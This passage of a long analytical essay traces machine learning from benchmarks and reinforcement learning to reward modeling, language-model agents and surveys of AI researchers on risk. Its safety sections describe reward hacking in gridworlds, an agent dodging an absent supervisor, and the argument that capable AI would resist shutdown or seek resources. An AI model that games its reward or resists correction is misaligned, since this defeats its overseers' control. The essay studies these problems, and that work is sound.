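The older way of judging research had not worked well either. Until the 1980s, DARPA gave a few laboratories large grants with few conditions. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and the grant holders had a "code of silence" about each other's failures. One could judge progress from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Researchers demonstrated programs on puzzles and toy worlds and promised that the programs would grow into something larger, but they rarely did. In 1984, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called for more rigorous evaluation.

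A shared test let an outsider win an argument without anyone's approval. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) includes an interview with a computer vision researcher who recalled the image-recognition contest of 2012. He said the best established methods had error rates between 27.0 and 27.7 per cent, while a neural network entered by a student of Geoffrey Hinton's who knew nothing about the field got 17 per cent. The best two established methods were only 0.15 points apart, so a gap of ten points left little room for doubt, and people who disliked the method had to take it seriously.

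Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after it let outsiders set its tasks, and largely for that reason. They base this on 45 interviews, archives and an analysis of about 90,000 papers. Their explanation is plausible, but they also credit larger data sets and faster computers for the success of neural networks, and nobody can test how the field would have done with the same computers but no benchmarks. They also see losses, because a field that rewards accuracy gives researchers little reason to work on methods that are easier to explain or need less computing.

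Statisticians had a similar argument. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho includes Leo Breiman among those who renewed an old call to reform academic statistics. Breiman described two cultures in a 2001 paper. One, which included most statisticians, assumed a model of how the data arose and estimated its parameters. The other treated that process as unknown and judged a rule by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman thought his colleagues relied far too much on the first approach.

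Neither culture needs an agent, and an accurate prediction can mislead an agent that has to choose what to do. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. A program may correctly predict that people who take it are more likely to die, which is useful to an insurer. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know what it does to the patient, and the same prediction could lead her to withhold a drug that works. The program would still score well on a hidden test set drawn from the same records, so the test wouldn't reveal this problem.

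### Citation maps and page counts

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the divisions within AI. They collected 27,656 publications from the Web of Science database that mention "artificial intelligence", took the 100 most cited authors, and linked those who were regularly cited together. A clustering program found two groups. One, which they call symbolic, contains McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Newell. The other, which includes Hinton and LeCun, they call connectionist, after the simple connected units that do the computing in neural networks.

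The connectionist cluster also contains Breiman, Mitchell and Vladimir Vapnik, none of whom is known mainly for neural networks, so it looks more like statistical learning in general. In the 1980s Mitchell worked on search and explanation-based learning, both symbolic subjects, yet later authors cite him alongside Hinton. This is consistent with machine learning having moved away from symbolic methods, but the map combines all years, and Mitchell's position may mostly reflect citations of his textbook.

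Researchers in the same cluster don't necessarily agree. Rodney Brooks, who built robots that acted without planning, appears with the planners he criticized, presumably because people discuss them together. The map shows two literatures that seldom overlap, but not which ideas either one took from decision theory.

Cardon and colleagues used search terms to build a symbolic collection of 65,522 publications and a connectionist one of 106,278, and compared how often other work cited each over time. The symbolic publications were cited more from the 1960s until the early 1990s, and the connectionist ones were clearly cited more from the mid-1990s. This timing matches Langley's account. But the symbolic search terms include "expert system" and the programming language Lisp, the connectionist ones are nearly all names for kinds of neural network, and neither list includes decision trees or reinforcement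 learning. The graph therefore compares two ways of building programs, either of which can be part of an agent.

Another measure is the space Russell and Norvig's textbook gives to machine learning. In the Global Edition of the fourth edition, machine learning takes up 205 pages (669 to 873) of more than a thousand. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, has 39 of those pages (801 to 839), and the chapter on reinforcement learning that follows has 34. Thirty-nine pages is not many for a subject that had dominated AI research for most of a decade. But these counts measure what the textbook took from machine learning, and are only weak evidence of influence in the other direction.

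### Ancestry, mathematics, money or benchmarks

Machine learning grew out of AI, and the first issue of its journal, in 1986, included a paper on Soar, so the field's origins don't explain why it moved away from agents. Over the following decade, it took in methods from statistics and pattern recognition, developed by people who had never used agents, and may have adopted the tasks those methods were usually applied to. This could explain part of the change, but if newcomers caused all of it, the researchers who started with planners should have kept working on them. Langley's report that interest in learning for planning declined and Mitchell's career both suggest that they didn't, but a count of what the early authors published later would be much better evidence.

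Neural networks also have agent-like machines in their ancestry. Cardon and colleagues trace them to the cybernetics of the 1940s, whose machines continually corrected their behaviour by comparing it with what happened in the world. Norbert Wiener's device for aiming anti-aircraft fire, for example, kept updating its forecast of a plane's path as the plane moved. Later researchers kept the error correction but usually calculated the errors from stored data.

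Mathematics explains part of the preference for data files. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's guarantees cover only independent examples from a fixed population, whereas an agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions. Reinforcement learning is the best test of how much mathematics mattered by itself, because it flourished even though it could not use the UCI data sets in the ordinary way and companies that wanted data mining had little use for grid worlds. Langley's explanation, that people liked the theory, seems the best available. Elegant mathematics therefore kept one kind of agent in the field while making classification more attractive.

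The timing is consistent with funding as a cause, because DARPA changed its funding terms just as the field began to narrow. The effect of funding is hard to separate from that of benchmarks, since DARPA supplied both, but the iris and mushroom datasets help distinguish them. No funder had an obvious need for a better iris classifier, and researchers kept producing them because the data were free and other researchers had published scores. Corporate demand would have pushed them towards customers' records instead.

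The ease of comparing results is therefore the best single explanation for why the field narrowed to one-step tasks. It also explains the same change in language and vision, where researchers had quite different backgrounds. The explanation is incomplete, since most of the 2011 conference papers used no UCI data. Counting the papers that tested a sequence of actions would be more informative than counting papers by the archive they used.

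Machine learning began with agents that had goals and plans but rarely calculated an expected utility. By 1997 most of its researchers worked on programs that had no plans, and they minimized an expected loss, which is an expected utility with the sign reversed. "Weak inheritance" therefore describes this change poorly, whichever of these explanations is right.

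## Reinforcement learning, from reward signals to language-model agents

Reinforcement learning is the main part of machine learning that kept the idea of an agent. A program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward over time. Its actions affect what it sees next, as a taxi's do. Langley complained that most of this research took place in tiny grid worlds, but even in a grid world, unlike in a file of iris measurements, the program's actions affect what it sees next.

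In supervised learning, the program gets the correct answer for each example, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets only a score for what it did. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the score to a film critic's rating. A critic can dislike a film without knowing how to make a better one, and could even rate it by watching the audience's reaction. Similarly, an engineer can reward a robot for walking without knowing which motor voltages produce a walk. But a robot that scores 6 can't tell whether it could have scored 9, so it has to keep trying other things.

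### Animals, matchboxes and an old library book

*Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, traces the field to psychologists' theories of animal learning. In 1911, Edward Thorndike proposed that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. In 1948, Alan Turing described a machine that would learn on this principle. It would make random choices wherever it had no instructions, then cancel them after a "pain" signal or make them permanent after a "pleasure" signal.

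In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses, with one box for each position and a colour of bead for each move. He drew a bead at random to choose a move, and after the game he added or removed beads in the boxes he had used. The machine's play improved with experience, although it contained no plan, model or goal.

Few early researchers studied learning by trial and error. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a network that learned this way in 1954, but their next paper was about classifying patterns. According to Barto, many researchers thought they were studying trial and error when their programs, including Rosenblatt's perceptron, were really correcting errors against known answers. In the late 1970s, Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to assess a theory by Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist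 who thought that each neuron seeks its own small equivalent of pleasure. Barto and Richard Sutton, then a graduate student, searched the earlier literature and found that AI researchers had mostly neglected this kind of learning.

The field's other ancestor is control theory, where Richard Bellman worked out how to calculate the best policy for a Markov decision process. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the same decade, used a closely related step, adjusting the score of a position towards the score of positions it expected to reach later. Barto found no publication in which either man cited the other. He adds that AI researchers long dismissed Bellman's method, dynamic programming, as a form of breadth-first search, citing Nils Nilsson's 1971 textbook on problem solving for this view. Those researchers overlooked that dynamic programming stores and reuses its results, which is why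 it is useful for learning.

In *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins describes how he connected the two traditions. At a machine learning workshop in 1987, he interrupted a talk to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning, and the speaker replied that it had all been done. Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some papers, including one from 1983 on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Watkins read it repeatedly on the flight home and looked for a theory to explain why its algorithm worked. He found one in his company's library, in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. The book assumed that the whole decision process was known. Watkins asked what a small animal inside the process could learn if it saw one state at a time. His answer became his thesis of May 1989.

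Reinforcement learning took its learning agent from psychology and its mathematics from control theory, not from AI textbooks. The AI textbook that Barto mentions had discouraged people from combining the two. These accounts are participants' memories, but Russell and Norvig's book can't be the origin, because its first edition appeared six years after Watkins's thesis. Reinforcement learning and the textbook tradition resemble each other largely because both use Bellman's equation.

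### The reward hypothesis

Barto and Sutton base reinforcement learning on what they call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. They credit the hypothesis to Michael Littman.

This is a stronger claim than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which gives an agent a utility for each complete outcome. The reward hypothesis adds that one can split the utility into amounts that arrive step by step and add up. For the passenger with a train to catch in 40 minutes, a reward of 1 for arriving on time works if the taxi's state includes a clock. Other goals fit less well. Suppose a company wants the highest average profit that keeps its chance of bankruptcy below 1 per cent. If its program loses 1,000 points for bankruptcy, it will still accept a 5 per cent chance whenever doing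 so adds more than 50 points of expected profit. One could raise the penalty, but a sufficiently profitable gamble would always outweigh it. (The company's preferences don't meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms either.)

Sutton and Barto count the calculation of reward as part of the environment, even if the circuit that does it is inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Russell and Norvig similarly insist that the score come from outside the agent. But drawing this boundary doesn't stop a real robot from reaching the circuit, and the agent, like AIXI, tries to increase the score it receives.

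They also advise designers to reward the result they want, not the steps they think will achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. Russell and Norvig give nearly the same advice in their footnote about the vacuum cleaner.

### One step of Q-learning

Watkins's algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*. It is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the program updates it:

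Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *s′* is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The discount factor is γ, as before, and the step size α determines how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The value implied by this step is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is 2.6 more than the current estimate. Because α is 0.5, the program moves its estimate halfway to 4.6 and stores 3.3. If the same thing happens again, it stores 3.95.

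The next state's value partly acts as a reward here, even though the program may not have received any reward in that state yet. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto links this to animal learning, where something that predicts a reward comes to act as a reward itself.

Bellman's method needs the probability of every possible next state, whereas Q-learning uses only the state that actually came next, and the random variation averages out over many visits. If the program keeps trying every action in every state and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate, its estimates approach the true values. Watkins had sketched a proof of this, but Peter Dayan, then a graduate student, pointed out that it did not show convergence with probability 1. They published a corrected proof together in 1992.

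A trained Q-learning program follows the expected-utility rule in that it picks the action with the highest estimated value. But it can't predict what its actions will do, so, like the robot with only a table of actions, it has to learn again if someone moves the goal.

Exploration can also reduce the reward an agent collects while it learns. Sutton and Barto describe a grid with a cliff along one edge, where each step loses 1 point and falling off loses 100. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right beside the cliff, which is best only for an agent that makes no random moves. During training it makes a random move one time in ten, so it sometimes falls. A similar algorithm called Sarsa takes its own random moves into account, learns a longer path away from the edge, and collects more reward during training. Watkins now thinks that reinforcement learning supplies only half an algorithm, and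 that the other half is controlling exploration.

Some early work went beyond grid worlds. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing more than a million games against itself, and it played nearly as well as the strongest people. Barto estimates that a single pass of conventional dynamic programming through all the positions would have taken more than 1,000 years on the computers of the time. Barto's student Robert Crites trained a controller for four elevators in a ten-storey building, using 60,000 hours of simulated time. In simulation, it did better than the best methods he and Barto knew of. Nobody tried it in a real building, because Crites finished his PhD and took a job doing something else.

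### A cleaning robot in machine learning's terms

Barto warns that, unlike a simulated elevator, a system that learns in the real world can hurt people, because optimization can satisfy the wording of a request and violate its purpose, as in the story of King Midas. He cites Norbert Wiener and Nick Bostrom, who shared this worry, and thinks designers of control systems have useful experience in managing the risk.

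In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues restated such worries as research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and their main example was a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because going around it takes longer |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one |
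| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone with the sweet wrappers, because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try a new way of mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

A fairly ordinary learning program could have all five problems, so the argument doesn't depend on Omohundro's claim that capable systems come to maximize expected utility, or on a robot that can rewrite its own code. This made the problems easier for machine learning researchers to work on, but left open how much they have to do with a machine that resists its owner.

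The problems also differ in how much agency they require. A medical screening program that only labels people still suffers from distributional shift when it is moved to a town where the disease is rarer. A system has to act on its surroundings to break a vase or put a mop in an electrical socket.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), turned problems like these into eight small games. Each has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which it never sees. In four of the games the two differ. In one, the agent has to move a box out of its way to reach a goal, and the performance function penalizes pushing the box where nobody can retrieve it. In another, a supervisor who is absent half the time punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, and the performance function penalizes the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is there. The agent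 that put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes also comes from this set.

The hidden function is Russell and Norvig's performance measure. Leike and colleagues tried two of the best learning algorithms of the time, and neither could solve the games satisfactorily. This is unsurprising in games where the two scores differ, because the algorithms had no information about the hidden one. The games are more useful for demonstrating the problem than for estimating how often real systems would have it.

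### Learning the reward from people

The following year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed a way to supply the missing information. It defines the agent alignment problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Formally, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process without a reward function. Success depends on what the user wants, which the user communicates separately.

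In their method, a program called a reward model learns from the user's feedback to predict what the user would approve of, and an agent learns by reinforcement to get high scores from the reward model. Both learn at the same time, so the user can correct the reward model when the agent finds a way to exploit it. The user only has to judge results. Someone who wants a robot to do a backflip can recognize a good one without knowing which joint movements caused it, because the learning algorithm works that out.

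Leike and colleagues assume that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as programs learned to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. They also assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They note an exception for yes-or-no answers, which can be as hard to check as to find, although asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier. For tasks too complex for anyone to judge alone, they suggest that agents trained earlier could help the user evaluate later ones.

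They justify the ambition by pointing out that if aligned behaviour is possible at all, some reward function makes it optimal. This is correct but establishes little, since some utility function makes even twitching optimal. The harder question is whether limited feedback will lead to the right function. They acknowledge that success isn't guaranteed and that the proposal isn't a finished plan.

Reward modeling and Russell's assistance game both treat the person's utility as something to learn. Russell's robot takes its remaining uncertainty about that utility into account when it acts, which gives it a reason to defer to the person. In the basic form of reward modeling, the agent maximizes the learned score as if it were correct, so the people who keep updating the reward model have to do the doubting.

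### From predicting text to using tools

Reward models became widely used a few years later, when developers applied them to language models. The resulting systems combine the two traditions that separated in the 1960s.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a very large collection of text. They adjust the model to lower its logarithmic loss on these predictions. This is risk minimization, as in pattern recognition, and a bad prediction doesn't change the text that follows.

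When someone uses the model, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. The training loss did not measure this effect.

Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the reward usually comes at the end. It may be the output of a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers, or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. When training on people's preferences, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

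maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the reply and *r* is the reward. KL measures how much the new model π differs from the starting model π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible replies, which start equally likely and have rewards of 2 and 1. With β at 1, the better reply gets a probability of 73 per cent. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Lowering β therefore moves the system from imitating text toward maximizing reward.

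When a model is trained on single replies, its answer to one request has no effect on the next request. If each complete reply counts as one action, the environment is episodic in Russell and Norvig's sense, like an image classifier's. (Reinforcement learning researchers use "episode" differently, to mean a whole game or task in which earlier moves affect later ones.) Training on longer tasks, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again, is much closer to taxi driving.

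To make such tasks possible, developers put the model inside a loop. The model writes a request to search the web, open a file or run a program. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. To repair a program, the model might read an error message, edit a file and run the tests again. The results are its percepts and the requests are its actions. Without the loop, the model can only write. The agent is therefore the model and the loop together, and what it can do depends heavily on the tools and permissions people give it.

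By Russell and Norvig's definition, a model that only chats is already an agent, because it receives and produces text. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree. They grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), the complexity of their goals, and generality. A Go program can play superbly and still rank low on generality, and it affects only a board. Adding tools to a chatbot raises its efficacy without changing the model.

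The newer definition is more useful for deciding which systems need oversight, but it doesn't include the textbook's standard of rationality. A system could rank highly on all four scales and still act inconsistently or pursue its goals badly. Researchers have started to test a separate question, whether language models have anything like a utility function.

### Tests of preference, error and knowledge

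In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistent preferences in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked the models which of two outcomes they preferred. They fitted a statistical model to these choices, giving each outcome an average utility and some random variation. A good fit means that a single ranking, with some noise, predicts most of the choices.

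The preferences of more capable models fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin flips would produce them a quarter of the time, so chance does not explain the consistency. More capable models also came closer to the expected-utility rule when the outcomes were lotteries. Some preferences were disturbing, such as those of GPT-4o, whose fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

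Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the method assumes that agency shows up as coherent choices. It also builds in one of those axioms, completeness, because the models had to choose one of two outcomes and couldn't answer that the two were equal or that they couldn't compare them. A person forced to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album would also give an answer, even if they couldn't compare the two. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. This is a sensible correction, but such a model may be unable to compare the outcomes rather than value them equally. The exchange rate for lives may also depend on the form of the question, and answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

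Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes instead. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), they asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, meaning a consistent tendency in one direction. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

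incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, many times each. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones. The researchers infer that failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

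Because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 1 to 0.5, total error drops from 9 to 1.5, but incoherence triples from 11 to 33 per cent. The remaining consistent error might still be the dangerous part. The test also assumes that a system with a stable goal makes stable mistakes. But a chess player can open differently in every game while always trying to win, and several different wrong answers to a physics question reveal little about what a model is trying to achieve.

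These results are compatible with Mazeika's, since a person can have firm opinions about which outcomes are better and still manage a long project badly. But Omohundro's chess robot would need both stable preferences and the ability to act on them over many steps, so evidence of stable preferences isn't enough to show that a model would behave like the robot.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals, each with up to *n* steps, its choices reveal how its environment works. For example, one could have a robot push a box 100 times and let it choose between two goals: the box slips at most *k* times, or it slips more than *k* times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches when *k* is about 10, the box slips about one time in ten.

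If the agent's chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, the error in a probability *P* recovered this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When *P* is 0.1, *n* is 101 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most about 0.04. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to 0.06. Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The procedure recovered the probabilities fairly well even when the agents failed badly at some goals.

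The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at many goals that someone else supplies, in a finite environment it can see completely. It doesn't assume a utility function or coherent preferences. A language model working on the internet meets neither condition on the environment. The result also doesn't cover a program that considers only its next step, or a Q-learning program trained for a single goal.

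Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an outsider could work out the probabilities from the agent's behaviour. The agent need not store them in a usable form or consult them when it plans. The theorem does make one part of the instrumental-goals argument more plausible, since an agent that can carry out many long tasks probably has knowledge it could use to predict the effect of disabling a switch. Whether it has any reason to disable the switch depends on its goals, which in the theorem are set by whoever gives the instructions.

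## What AI researchers say about the argument from agents

Several people have asked AI researchers for their views, and the answers suggest that unfamiliarity with Omohundro's argument only partly explains why some doubt that a capable machine would resist being switched off. Someone can spend a career on classifiers without having to consider a machine that plans, so some of the doubters may never have come across the argument, but others may know it and think it is wrong.

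### What conference authors make of Russell's argument

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The numbers of respondents below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecasts come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. Each forecast is the year by which respondents thought there was an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

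| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six venues the year before. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed over the years.

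In one survey question, respondents read a short statement by Russell and rate how important a problem it describes. Russell equates good decisions with high expected utility, worries about wrong objectives, and claims that capable machines will seek survival and resources. In the earlier surveys, most respondents called the problem at least moderately important.

So most of these researchers don't dismiss the argument when they read it. That doesn't show they knew it beforehand, because the question describes both the rational agent and the worry. The question also allows only one answer for two claims. Anyone who has trained programs has probably seen one get a high score in a way nobody wanted, and could agree with Russell for that reason without believing the program would ever try to acquire resources.

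The surveys' best-known question is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2023. These answers are even weaker evidence about the argument from agents, since a respondent could be thinking of a war fought with AI weapons.

Wording affects these answers too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the 2023 result by noting that four versions of the question got similar answers. The median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth, which mentioned people losing control of AI systems. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so it should be no more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Mentioning the mechanism seems to have made catastrophe more believable. The forecasts in the table are just as sensitive to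 wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2042 to 2098.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed the 2023 survey, all about a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines gave a poor idea of how mixed opinions were. Katja Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent.

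Because the response rate was low, the results could differ greatly from the views of everyone invited. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents gave the catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance. If only 30 per cent of the people who didn't reply would have given it that chance, the figure for everyone invited would be 32 per cent. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

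### Knowing the name and knowing the idea

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked researchers what they know. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on his own fellowship programme in Cambridge.

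Only 21 per cent said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 16 per cent who knew a little. Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the term, which is too low because it excludes those who knew a little or recognized the name.

Whether respondents know the terms on this list is weak evidence of whether they understand the ideas. "Empirical risk minimization" was unfamiliar, in the same sense, to 43 per cent of them, although anyone who has trained a classifier has at least tried to minimize its average loss on the examples. Someone could likewise understand why a chess robot might resist being unplugged without having heard of instrumental convergence.

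Field found that 51 per cent of respondents agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 37 per cent knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14 per cent of the sample must therefore have expected such drives without knowing the term. Their reasons may have been unrelated to Omohundro's. He argued that a machine would protect itself because this serves its goal, whereas these respondents may have expected the drives to emerge as a by-product of training, or may have got the idea from a film.

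### Where the disagreement lies

Field describes two outlooks, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". He identified them by finding statements that tended to go together, not by sorting people into two camps and counting them. For example, someone who thinks people can always switch off a misbehaving AI is also more likely to think the risks are overstated. He linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other, so plenty of people must hold a mixture of both outlooks.

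The average answers, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), are more informative:

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

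The three groups give similar answers about whether the drives will appear, but they differ much more on whether people could still switch the machine off and on how worried to be. If this pattern held in a larger sample, it would mean that many researchers accept something like Omohundro's conclusion about drives but doubt that the drives would lead to disaster.

But the sample is tiny. The safety researchers' nine averages, including the four shown here, are consistent with a group of seven people, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of fourteen. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so their averages are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general think.

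Interviews show why people disagree better than rating scales do. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large conferences. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates recruited them by cold email and paid them for a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first presented the argument that it is hard to give an AI system the right objective, then the argument that such a system would have instrumental reasons to resist correction, and asked whether each seemed valid.

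Researchers were divided on both. Two common objections to the instrumental argument were that designers would not choose a loss function that creates such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would be monitoring the system.

The objection about loss functions holds for character-recognition systems and most other machine learning systems. It is harder to defend for a system that developers reward for finishing long tasks. According to the objection about oversight, a machine might have a reason to resist but would not get away with it. That is a claim about security and institutions, so knowing more about rational agents would not settle it.

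Both objections reject the argument and don't come from ignorance of it, since Gates had just explained it. But some interviewees had probably first heard it only minutes before they answered. Their replies show which premise they found least convincing then, and they might have chosen a different one after a week's thought.

Field transcribed 42 of Gates's interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most important into statements in his survey. One survey respondent wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This person has the concept of an agent but denies that it applies to language models. Giving a model tools weakens the claim that it is non-agential, but doesn't show that it has motives of its own.

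Field also cites Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches to AI safety. Engineers reason from existing systems and the faults those systems already have. Researchers who take the philosophical approach consider very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that no present system could carry out. An engineer may understand every step of Omohundro's argument and find no mistake in it, but still give it little weight because it concerns a machine nobody has built.

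### Whether hearing the argument changes minds

Field suspects that doubts about AI risk come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. In his data, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that the risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 29 per cent thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The first group had only about 23 people, so the gap amounts to roughly three people. People who already worry about AI could also be more likely to read about it and learn the term.

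An experiment in the same survey tests Field's explanation better, but gives it little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell about the dangers of misaligned AI and a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. If people doubted the argument only because they hadn't heard it, Russell's passage should have changed their minds. Respondents rated it the most convincing of the four, but their opinions changed very little, and Field could not establish that any of the texts had an effect. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect a small change. Five minutes of reading is also very little exposure to an argument.

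Gates's conversations were a more intensive intervention. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is more encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the argument, but there was no comparison group, and people may say that a conversation affected them out of politeness to the person who paid them. Those who reported a lasting effect also did not necessarily come to agree with the argument.

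### Worry without the argument

Newer studies find a lot of concern, much of it unrelated or only loosely related to a machine's goals. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concerns they raised most often were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. Both could happen even if machines did exactly as they were told. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, which is a good reason not to treat a survey of conference authors as the view of the people building the most capable systems.

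The news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Most respondents, however, thought the main dangers lay in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, and a researcher can expect a catastrophe from these without expecting a machine to pursue one. A small poll by a news outlet is weak evidence about the whole field, but the pattern matches the interviews.

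### A study that would separate the explanations

None of these surveys asks researchers where they got their view of AI. A researcher who thinks of a system as an agent may have got the idea from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a course on reinforcement learning or a novel.

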